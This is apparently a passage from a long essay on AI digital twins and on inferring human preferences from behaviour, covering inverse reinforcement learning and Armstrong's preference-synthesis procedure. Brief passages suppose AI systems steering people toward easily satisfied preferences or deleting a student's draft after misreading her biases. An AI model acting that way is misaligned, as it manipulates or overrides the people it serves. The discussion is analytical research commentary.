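Park and colleagues ran the twins of 200 participants twice with identical settings. The twins with interviews and survey answers repeated 95% of their survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs after two weeks. The difference was larger in the games, where twins repeated 87% to 89% of their choices, depending on the material they had, and participants repeated 53%.

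The twins' repeatability doesn't show that they have captured stable preferences underneath people's erratic answers, because a model that always gave the same wrong answer would repeat itself 100% of the time. The twins' choices in the games were highly repeatable but did little to predict which participants were generous. The comparison is also uneven, because the participants had two weeks to forget their answers or change their minds, while the twins processed the same text again.

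How consistently a twin repeats its answers also depends on the model. In a smaller test, GPT-4o twins built from interviews repeated 79% of their survey answers, slightly less than the participants did. Opus 5.5 twins repeated about 96%, but their accuracy was only four points higher, so most of the extra consistency evidently did not come from predicting the participants better.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

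Peng, Gui and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which *Science Advances* published in 2026. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, started from a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new sub-studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 people took part.

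Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the scale's range, then subtracting the result from 1. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Twins given all 500-odd answers averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographic information averaged 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant, and a model with no personal information averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, because a wrong answer still gets partial credit for being close.

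The researchers also calculated how well the twins' answers to each question tracked differences between people. By this measure, the personal data did help. The average correlation was 0.20 with all the answers, 0.145 with only demographics and 0.08 with no personal data. But 0.20 is low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern when they tested six models on 17 decision tasks from the original dataset. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, the correlations were no higher than random answers could produce. The study did not include Opus 5.5, a stronger model that might do somewhat better.

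More information about a person doesn't always improve predictions. When Zhang and Ma asked models to predict people's answers to personality questions, giving the models only the most relevant facts worked nearly as well as giving them everything available, and occasionally better. This weakens the premise that a system's advantage comes from having more data.

Peng and colleagues had doubts about the first Stanford study because its data were not public and they could not tell how closely the interviews resembled the questions the twins had to answer. The revised version partly addresses these doubts by checking for overlapping questions, and academics can apply for the survey responses, though not the interviews. Three of the Stanford study's researchers also cofounded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding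 the company.

### Why the two correlations differ

Park and colleagues at Stanford report a correlation of 0.86 between the personality profiles of participants and their best twins. This is much higher than Columbia's 0.20, but the two correlations measure different things. The Stanford team correlated each person's scores across several traits with her twin's scores, then averaged over people, whereas the Columbia team correlated answers across people for one question at a time.

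Suppose Ana rates chocolate, bread and cabbage 9, 6 and 2 out of 10, and her friend Ben rates them 8, 7 and 1. A model that predicts 8, 6 and 2 for everyone correlates with each of them at about 0.98 or higher across the three foods, even though it has only learned that people tend to prefer chocolate to cabbage. Its predictions don't show which friend likes chocolate more, and a correlation across people would expose this.

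Stanford's interview-based twins correlated with participants' personality scores at 0.83 when the researchers compared traits within each person, but at 0.56 when they compared people on each trait. For the economic games, the same change reduced the correlation from 0.48 to 0.11. The personality figure of 0.56 is still well above Columbia's average, probably partly because a two-hour conversation reveals more about someone's personality than a questionnaire reveals about whether they will share an article they have never seen.

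Testing how well a system predicts preferences requires both calculations. Comparing options within one person comes closer to measuring a preference, but a system can do well at that by knowing what most people like, as GPT-5.4 did with the life stories. Comparing across people tests whether a ranking is specifically Ana's, and digital twins so far look weakest on that test.

### The direction of the errors

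Several of the errors researchers have found in twins point in a consistent direction, so they would not cancel out over many questions as random errors partly would.

AI twins of individuals can stereotype, answering as a typical member of the person's group would. When Park and colleagues built twins from a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves, the twins agreed with a prediction based on demographics 75% of the time and with the actual participant only 60% of the time. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers instead agreed more often with the participant (73%) than with the demographic prediction (69%).

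Twins' answers also vary too little from one person to the next. The spread of the Opus 5.5 twins' survey answers was 70% of the participants' spread when the twins were given only demographics, and 87% when they were given interviews and survey answers. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because the best guess about an uncertain answer is usually closer to the average than the true answer is. The decision trees, which are not language models, also had a narrower spread than the participants, at 85%.

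A more serious flaw is that the twins' opinions fit together too neatly. Participants' attitudes correlated with their political ideology at an average of 0.26, compared with 0.38 for the best Opus 5.5 twins and 0.57 for twins given only demographics. One Republican participant strongly supported his party on immigration but also favoured abortion rights and legal marijuana. A system that changed his views on abortion to match his party's would make him more coherent by the standards of American politics, but it would represent him less accurately.

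Twins can also be too rational. Zhang and Ma tested their models for 16 well-known biases that the human participants had shown, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model. In one task, people do best by betting on the more likely outcome every time. All the models did this, but only 30% of people did. Another task tests omission bias, the tendency to mind harm caused by acting more than harm caused by doing nothing. People typically refuse the vaccine offered in this task about 45% of the time. The five models for which Zhang and Ma give refusal rates refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

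Researchers at St Petersburg State University and their colleagues interviewed 645 people, gave the transcripts to five AI models, and compared the models' predictions with the participants' results on 38 psychological measures. The models overestimated people's kindness and honesty and underestimated their narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and materialism, according to CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, a news report based on the university's account of a paper in *IEEE Access*. The models did better on traits that come out fairly directly in conversation, such as religiosity and extraversion, than on hidden anxiety or ideas about justice. Interviewees may have presented themselves as kinder than they are, but the models could also have made the predictions more flattering.

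### Correcting a person or replacing her

Someone who believes that a reconstruction can be better than the original might see a few of these errors as improvements. If Ana's twin is more rational than she is, its answers might be what she would prefer if she were thinking clearly, but they could equally be the model's default answers, produced without using the information about her.

A twin's answers may differ from Ana's because it has worked out what she would want on reflection, or because the model is falling back on its defaults. One way to tell is to look at how the model answers without any information about her. If the twin has worked out what she would want, the differences should depend on who she is, and other people's twins should differ from them in other ways. If everyone's twin moves towards the same default, the model is the more likely source of the change.

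The Stanford games look more like the second case. With no personal information, Opus 5.5 sent half of its money in the trust game and contributed half in the public goods game, where players pay into a shared pot. Twins given survey answers and two hours of interview stayed close to those defaults, sending 52% and contributing 56% on average, while the participants sent 68% and contributed 74%. Personal information made more difference in the prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperated every time without it, while the best-informed twins cooperated 70% of the time and the participants 64%.

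"Too rational" doesn't accurately describe all these errors. In the trust game, recipients returned an average of 47% of the tripled money, so a player would have earned the most by sending everything. The participants came closer to doing this than their twins did. Sending half was less profitable and wasn't what the participants wanted to do, though it may look sensible.

A model whose answers differ from most people's in the same direction may still be right, because people often share mistakes. In another of Zhang and Ma's tasks, an irrelevant number influences people's estimates of how many African countries there are. Three of the models nearly always gave the correct figure of 54. Those twins failed to predict what people would say, but most people would happily accept the correction, which concerns a fact unrelated to their preferences.

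The vaccine question is different because twins can make the same error about two parents who refuse for different reasons. One parent might have misunderstood the risks, and would probably welcome her twin's correction. Another might understand the risks but believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If her twin accepted the vaccine on her behalf, it would replace her moral view with another one.

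## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person prefers

The two parents who refuse the vaccine leave identical records, so a system given only their refusals could not determine whether either had made a mistake. The same difficulty arises with almost any behaviour, because what a person does depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only what she does.

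### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what she does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. The inverse method starts from the person's behaviour, assumes a rule by which she chooses, such as Boltzmann rationality, and searches for a reward function that would lead someone following that rule to behave as she did. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, thought that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation.

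Even an observer who knows exactly how a person chooses cannot fully recover her rewards. If she always takes the best option, doubling every reward does not change her choices. Under Boltzmann rationality, where she takes better options more often but not always, doubling would make her favour them more strongly. In both cases, she behaves the same if she receives a bonus for entering a situation and a deduction on leaving it that is larger by just enough to offset her discounting of later rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the proof that behaviour in one environment cannot determine such bonuses.

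This ambiguity is often manageable. Doubling every reward doesn't change how the options rank, and an observer can learn more by watching the person in other environments. The 2026 review describes a proof that, if those environments differ in the right way, the inferred rewards will carry over to new environments even when the observer hasn't fully identified them. But all of this assumes that the observer knows how the person chooses.

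### One record, any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so that

p(R) = π

The planner includes all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the observer knows π perfectly, which no real system could, and ask what the observer can conclude about R.

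The answer is nothing. For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore the rewards and output π regardless. Three of the explanations that fit are especially simple:

- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else.
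- She cares about nothing, so every reward is 0, and she acts as she does out of pure habit.

Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour, including a realistic pair, have a reversed pair that fits equally well. The reversed pair flips the sign of every reward and uses a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

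A system designed to help a person could fail badly if it relied on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible shortfall. Behaviour rules out no reward function, so that one could be the person's.

### Dessert every night

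Ana's friend Ben says he wants to eat less sugar, and he has eaten dessert every night for a year. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | What Ben wants | How he chooses | Desserts predicted in 365 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants dessert | Dessert is worth 1 and going without is worth 0 | He takes the better option | 365 |
| He wants to be healthy but is weak-willed | Dessert gives 4 points of pleasure tonight and costs 7 points of health tomorrow | He gives tomorrow half the weight of tonight | 365 |
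| He wants to avoid dessert and systematically fails | Dessert is worth −1 and going without is worth 0 | He takes the worse option | 365 |

The weak-willed Ben uses hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of temptation in which an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. At the table, dessert is worth 4 − 7/2, or 0.5, so he eats it. The evening before, it was worth 4/2 − 7/3, or about −0.33, so he planned to skip it.

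All three explanations give the actual record a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them made that evidence more likely. A system that starts out treating weak will as twice as likely as a plain liking for dessert will therefore end the year with the same odds, and ten more years of desserts wouldn't change them. Yet a waiter who believed Ben wanted dessert would bring the menu, while one who believed he was weak-willed might not.

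Ben's statement that he wants less sugar is also behaviour, so it does not settle what he prefers. He may want dessert and also want people to think he is careful about his health, and the second want could explain what he says.

Other actions would be better evidence of what Ben prefers, but they can also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose he asks his partner on Sunday to stop buying ice cream. Most people would take this as strong evidence that he eats it out of weak will, since someone who simply wanted dessert would have no reason to ask. But perhaps Ben has picked up a guilt about sugar that he doesn't really endorse, and he asks because he feels it most on Sundays. In that case the request is the mistake, and he prefers the dessert. People disagree about whether someone like Ben is more himself when he makes the plan or when he breaks it.

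### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three simple explanations above come very close to that minimum, because each adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

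A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has to describe their biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A realistic explanation has to specify how large this effect is for each kind of good and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and it needs similar details for every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones, so favouring simpler explanations counts against it.

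They offer this last step as a conjecture, with only informal arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation takes a single character. Their results depend on a "reasonable" language, one in which a short program can express steps such as reversing a sign.

The mirror image is harder to rule out, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing all the signs takes very little code, so an account on which Ben wants the opposite of what he actually wants is about as simple as the correct one. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule out the absurd explanations either. Some have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three simplest absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that others would take their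 place, and that most such proposals are motivated by a wish to avoid the result and have no independent justification.

All learning from data needs assumptions, but wrong assumptions about a person's preferences may never lead to a wrong prediction. A wrong account of Ben's preferences can go on predicting his desserts perfectly, whereas a wrong theory of the weather will sooner or later produce a wrong forecast.

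Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. To infer preferences from behaviour, a system needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions, and the practical question is which ones to give a machine.

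### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

A designer can build assumptions about how people go wrong into the system. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. The shop had a closer branch, so her route makes little sense if she set out for doughnuts. The model infers that Alice either chooses largely at random or didn't foresee the temptation. If she didn't foresee it, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past them.

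In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model that doesn't account for temptation would infer that she prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. They asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the café. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split and is only weak evidence that people reason as the model does.

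The normative assumption is that discounting is a flaw in how people choose, and that their real preferences are the ones they would have without it. Ben's case shows how much this assumption matters. If he doesn't discount at all, his desserts imply that he values tomorrow's health at less than 4 points, the value of the pleasure. If he gives tomorrow half weight, he could value it at anything up to 8 points, so he may care almost twice as much about his health as about dessert.

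A change of mind is not always a lapse, either. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic theory paper, suggests judging a person's welfare by her earlier preferences if temptation changed them, but by her later ones if the cause was something like illness or parenthood. This is sensible, but someone has to decide first which kind of change occurred.

A system that assumes the wrong bias can infer preferences a person does not have. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who underestimates the work a paper will take. She expects to need two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that explains her behaviour only by impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and then delete her draft so that she can do it again.

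If an observer knows how a person is biased, her behaviour can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational person's would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person backs away from the hole regardless of which reward she prefers, so the observer learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better. But an observer who doesn't know that she is an optimist could conclude that she cares far more about the reward than she does.

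### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No designer will describe human error perfectly, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors in the description can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order and 0.5 means that the two are almost unrelated.

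One of their theorems concerns the discount rate, meaning how much less a person cares about a reward for each step she has to wait. If the system assumes even a slightly wrong rate, the inferred rewards are not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true ones. Suppose a reward function gives Ben a bonus of 990 points today and takes away 1,000 tomorrow. If he values tomorrow at 99% of today, the two cancel and have no effect on what he does. If he values it at 98%, the loss counts for only 980 and he is 10 points ahead, which could outweigh everything else he cares about. Two reward functions can therefore be interchangeable at one discount rate but very different at a rate close to it.

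Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the environment, such as a wrong estimate of how likely an action is to succeed. Small errors in measuring behaviour can also make the inferred preferences very wrong. Someone who very slightly prefers fish to stew and someone who very slightly prefers stew to fish both choose almost at random, so a small error in estimating how often they pick each dish can reverse the inferred preference.

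Errors about β, the measure of reliability in the Boltzmann formula, are harmless by comparison, because even a badly wrong β leaves the inferred ranking intact if the rest of the model is correct. But the difference between a Ben who loves dessert and a Ben who is weak-willed is mostly in how much weight he gives the future, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

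They prove what a method can guarantee in the worst case and don't show that large errors are typical. They suggest that the problem might shrink if designers limited the reward functions the system considers, although the true one would have to remain among them. They also leave open whether the result about discount rates extends to hyperbolic discounting. They still regard their findings as a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want, rather than just to imitate them.

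### Learning the mistakes from data

A designer could let the system learn the planner and the rewards together instead of specifying people's errors. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to temptation. The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could check the system's inferences against them.

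The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned, after first training it on perfectly rational agents. A planner acting on the inferred rewards earned 86% of the available reward on average, compared with 67% for a system that assumed the agents were perfectly rational and 80% for one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Without the rational starting point, the figure fell to 3%, so this version had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. Yet it was the best at predicting their behaviour. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it was more accurate than the version that earned 86% for every type of agent, correctly predicting between 62% and 73% of moves, compared with between 56% and 64%.

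The normative assumption here is that people are close to rational. That seems reasonable for someone crossing a room, but less obviously right for Ben. Because he always eats dessert, such a system would probably conclude that he wants to. When Shah and colleagues also gave the system some tasks with known rewards, the average rose to 89.5%. For a real person, someone would first have to establish what she wanted in those tasks. The method also assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and Shah and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

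*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) replaces the assumption that people are nearly rational with the weaker one that they become so with practice. It proves that some methods can then infer a learner's rewards with guaranteed accuracy, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The weaker assumption suits a beginner at chess, whose early blunders shouldn't count as preferences, but it suits Ben less well. If he still eats dessert every night after ten years, a system built on this assumption has to conclude that he wanted it.

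### Looking inside the person

Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in people's mental models rather than in their behaviour. He and Mindermann illustrate the idea with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls instead of folding.

Alice may call because she wants to win the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he does have them. These opposite motives lead to the same action. But an observer who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

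This works only if the observer knows what the parts of Alice's reasoning stand for. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, the steps are lines of code with helpful names. A brain has no such labels, so someone has to decide which of its states represent Bob's cards and which represent Alice's desire for him to win.

Examining a person's thoughts also doesn't settle which of them count as preferences. Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons within a person's mental model between two situations that differ in one respect. Ben probably has several about dessert. He thinks he would be healthier but the evening would be duller without it, and he would rather not be someone who counts calories. Counting all of these as preferences, but not the pull he feels when the plate arrives, is a normative assumption too. Even then, the system needs a way to combine them.

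### Borrowing judgements from text

People have written a great deal about temptation, regret and self-deception, and language models have learned from much of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such models may approximate what evaluative words mean, and that people's decisions alone may not contain enough information to teach a system those meanings. A language model that read about Ben would probably call him weak-willed, as many human readers would.

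The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the text contains the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks. But those assumptions come from the people who wrote it, and people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice between some gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

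A system that relies on common opinion about what counts as a mistake will serve people with uncommon values worst. If most writers regard refusing a vaccine as an error, a language model may treat a parent's moral objection as an error too. This may be why the digital twins accepted the vaccine far more often than people typically do, although Zhang and Ma's results don't establish the cause.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose resource rationality as a more principled source of assumptions. On this approach, apparent mistakes are often a sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A system that assumes this gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail. They acknowledge that part of its appeal is normative, since it tries to make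 sense of people as rational. Such a system would probably favour Ben's Sunday plan over his choice at the table. Ben might agree with that, but someone who thinks she plans too much might not.

### What more data can settle

The second premise of the argument for reconstruction was that a system can use more data about people than they can, and apply it more evenly. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes an observer who already has all possible behavioural data. A digital twin that matched 100% of Ben's choices instead of 73% would only meet that starting assumption.

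Data can reveal a lot about a person's preferences once the system makes an assumption about that person's errors. If it assumes that Ben's errors come from temptation, it can learn something from his request about the ice cream, and a year of such requests could show how much he values his health. Interpreting the comparisons between answers that companies use to train chatbots also requires an assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that this training can produce useful behaviour, but that the comparisons only partly determine the underlying rewards, and that treating those rewards as a measure of people's welfare needs further justification.

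The premise therefore holds for forecasting but not for correcting people, because applying data evenly to Ben's Sundays and his dinners doesn't show which of them is the mistake. The system could ask him, and for many purposes that is the best thing to do. But his answer settles the question only under another normative assumption, that he is the authority on his own mistakes.

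## How conflicting preferences are combined into one ordering

Even if everyone agreed on which of Ben's attitudes are preferences and which are lapses, the preferences would still conflict. He thinks that without dessert he would be healthier but his evenings would be duller. Synthesis combines such preferences into one ordering. Stuart Armstrong set out a procedure for it in a 2019 research agenda. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this route to safe AI is possible, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

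### Collecting partial preferences

Armstrong's procedure starts from the partial preferences in people's mental models, such as a preference for being rich over being poor. A person has only a few of these comparisons in mind at any moment, and a system has to ask questions to bring out the rest.

Asking people questions can change their preferences or create new ones. Armstrong thinks longer interactions can produce more extreme preferences. If the system's success depends on satisfying the preferences it records, it also has an incentive to steer the person towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

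Armstrong therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. Asking Ana whether she would rather live near her parents or near a big library would qualify, unless the questioner first gave her a two-hour lecture on family duty. The procedure also counts answers she would have given to questions nobody asked. There could be millions of these, so any real system would have to estimate nearly all of them.

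Each partial preference needs a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as a world in which plants are conscious, because people's ordinary concepts may break down there. He acknowledges that the person might feel completely certain about such cases, so it is the designer who decides to reduce the weight.

The procedure also tries to remove factual mistakes. Suppose someone wants to date a particular man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. Armstrong's system would record preferences for happiness and respect, and would steer her away from the man if dating him would not bring them. It would not correct her values in the same way. Armstrong says an honest synthesis of a selfish or bigoted person's preferences will also be selfish or bigoted.

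### Generalising and adding

The next step is to group similar partial preferences and extend them to cases the person hasn't considered. A fear of being mugged in a certain alley might become a preference against violence and theft in every possible situation. The system then puts the extended preferences on a common scale and adds them up:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …

Here u₁(x) is how well situation x satisfies the first preference, w₁ is that preference's weight, and so on.

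Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in compromise, because people's preferences are rarely complete opposites. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. But a weighted sum produces a compromise only if a good one is available. Suppose Ben gives pleasure and health equal weight. Cake scores 10 for pleasure and 0 for health, and no dessert scores the reverse, so each totals 10. If fruit scores 7 on both, its total of 14 beats them. If it scores only 4 on both, its total of 8 loses to them. Ana can't take a third of each job, so her problem may be more like the second case.

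Armstrong treats combining different people's preferences as a separate problem. Adding weighted utilities is an obvious method here too, but he notes in *Combining individual preference utility functions* that many people have preferences about what others do or experience, which complicates a simple sum.

When combining one person's preferences, Armstrong would not simply add up identity preferences, which are about what kind of person to be. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world, and in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere could wipe one out. He suggests combining identity preferences with a smooth minimum, a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score.

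Suppose Ben wants to be both a good father and a good musician. A life that scores 9 for fatherhood and 1 for music has the same sum as a life that scores 5 for each. The minimum is 1 for the first life and 5 for the second, and a smooth minimum also favours the balanced life. Some people would prefer the lopsided life, and Armstrong accepts that a person's own view of the trade-off should ultimately decide. He keeps the two kinds of preference apart as a precaution, partly because of a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand over one mental task after another to machines until nothing of themselves remains.

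### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

Ben may wish he cared less about sugar, and Ana may not want to base her life on pay. In Armstrong's procedure, meta-preferences like these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. A weak meta-preference needn't override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour shouldn't cancel a strong love for a particular person.

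Meta-preferences can also apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a system that rewarded simplicity might keep increasing that preference's weight. Armstrong avoids such loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels and letting each one affect only preferences at lower levels. He has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a robot that sorts blue eggs (bleggs) and red cubes (rubes) from a conveyor belt. The robot prefers bleggs to be in the blegg bin, and it dislikes any object on the belt moving further right, towards the exit. But it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else.

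A utility function needs a number for both groups of situations, so the procedure gives them the same average value. Places further along the belt have to score lower, so places near the start must score above the average. The utility function therefore rates a blegg at the start of the belt higher than a blegg on the floor, although the robot had no such preference. Armstrong calls these values very odd. They disappear when he gives the robot a meta-preference that only the bins should matter.

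### Aiming for an adequate result

Armstrong acknowledges that human preferences are "very far from being utility functions", but he wants to turn them into one because he expects the result to be stable. He thinks people and AI systems will soon be able to modify themselves, and that preferences in any other form will tend to drift as they do. He would rather start from an adequate utility function than let people's values change until they happen to stabilize. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between systems or situations.

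Armstrong describes the result as constructed rather than discovered. He says that moral theories that posit a single correct utility function for each person provide no workable way to find it, and he thinks it would be dangerous to build a system on the assumption that one exists. He calls a few choices in his own procedure arbitrary and hopes that different choices would all lead to acceptable outcomes.

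The last step is to check for disasters. The procedure already provides some protection because it includes the person's general preferences in the sum. If extending her preferences about pain and autonomy somehow pointed towards killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would weigh against that result. Armstrong would also allow a final check against a few criteria that don't fit the format of ordinary preferences. He argues that people only partly understand some of their worries about how such a process could go wrong, and that forcing these worries into the standard format might lose what they do understand.

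A rough version could pass this check. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Anyone can see that this goes against most people's preferences, so he expects a very intelligent AI to see it too, even if its estimate of their utility function is poor in other ways. That is a reasonable standard for preventing catastrophe, but stating someone's preferences better than she can requires a much higher one. None of Ana's three job offers is a disaster, so any ranking of them would pass the check.

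### Three rules for Ana's job offers

Ana's circle of answers puts city over research with strength 3, and research over home-town and home-town over city with strength 1 each. One common way to turn such answers into scores is least squares. It looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to the strengths she stated, by minimising

(city − research − 3)² + (research − home − 1)² + (home − city − 1)²

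When the person has compared every pair, each option's score is its average margin, counting a margin of 0 against itself. The city job wins by 3 and loses by 1, so its score is (3 − 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The home-town job wins by 1 and loses by 1, so its score is 0. The research job wins by 1 and loses by 3, so its score is −0.67. The city job therefore ranks first, the home-town job second and the research job third.

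This ranking reverses two of Ana's three judgements: her preference for the research job over the home-town job, and for the home-town job over the city job. This happens because the differences between any three scores must add up to 0 around the circle, while the strengths of Ana's preferences add up to 5. Least squares removes this excess by subtracting 1.67 from each strength. Her strong preference for city over research shrinks from 3 to 1.33, and the two weaker ones drop from 1 to −0.67, so they reverse.

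A different rule looks for the ranking that overturns the least total strength. Three jobs have six possible rankings.

| Ranking, best job first | Judgements overturned | Total strength overturned |
|---|---|---|
| City, research, home-town | Home-town over city | 1 |
| Home-town, city, research | Research over home-town | 1 |
| City, home-town, research | Research over home-town; home-town over city | 2 |
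| Research, home-town, city | City over research | 3 |
| Home-town, research, city | City over research; research over home-town | 4 |
| Research, city, home-town | City over research; home-town over city | 4 |

The minimum-reversal rule ties the first two rankings, which differ on whether Ana should take the city job or go home. The least-squares ranking comes third because it overturns twice as much as either of them.

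Both rules are defensible, but they suit different kinds of error. Adjusting all three of Ana's answers makes sense if each was slightly distorted, while overturning only one makes more sense if that one was a slip and the other two were right. Her answers don't show which happened, or whether she made any error at all. Choosing a rule therefore requires another normative assumption, like the ones needed to tell Ben's preferences from his lapses.

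A third rule might let Ana's meta-preferences adjust the strengths first. Suppose she doesn't want to be ruled by pay, so the system reduces the strength of her preference for city over research, which was 3. If it reduces the strength to 2, the ranking is still city, home-town, research. If it reduces it to 1, all three strengths are equal and least squares ties the three jobs at 0. If it reduces it to 0.5, the ranking reverses and the research job comes first. The result depends on the size of the reduction, which Ana's wish, though sincere, probably doesn't specify.

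The result also depends on which questions the system asks. If it never asks Ana to compare the home-town and city jobs, her other two answers are consistent, and both rules rank the jobs city, research, home-town. Omitting either of the other questions instead puts a different job first, again with no visible contradiction. A system that has only some of a person's answers may therefore overestimate how consistent they are.

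These rules agree when a person's answers are consistent, and many sets of answers are probably close to consistent. The rules disagree where she contradicts herself, which is where someone might want a synthesis. The system can at least report how bad the conflict is. The squares of Ana's stated strengths add up to 11, and the squared errors of the least-squares scores add up to 8.33. The scores therefore account for only about a quarter of the total squared strength, and showing her the ranking without that proportion would make it look far better supported than it is.

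Letting Ana choose the rule could lead to a regress, because she may also have conflicting preferences about rules, and combining those requires another rule. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a similar problem for any system that tries to learn what to value for its own sake, since judging one such value against another seems to require a further standard. Armstrong stops the regress by using his standard procedure at the highest level, even for people who have meta-preferences against it. The answer therefore depends on both the designer's rule and Ana's attitudes, since attitudes of different strengths would have produced different scores.

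### How much consistency is worth

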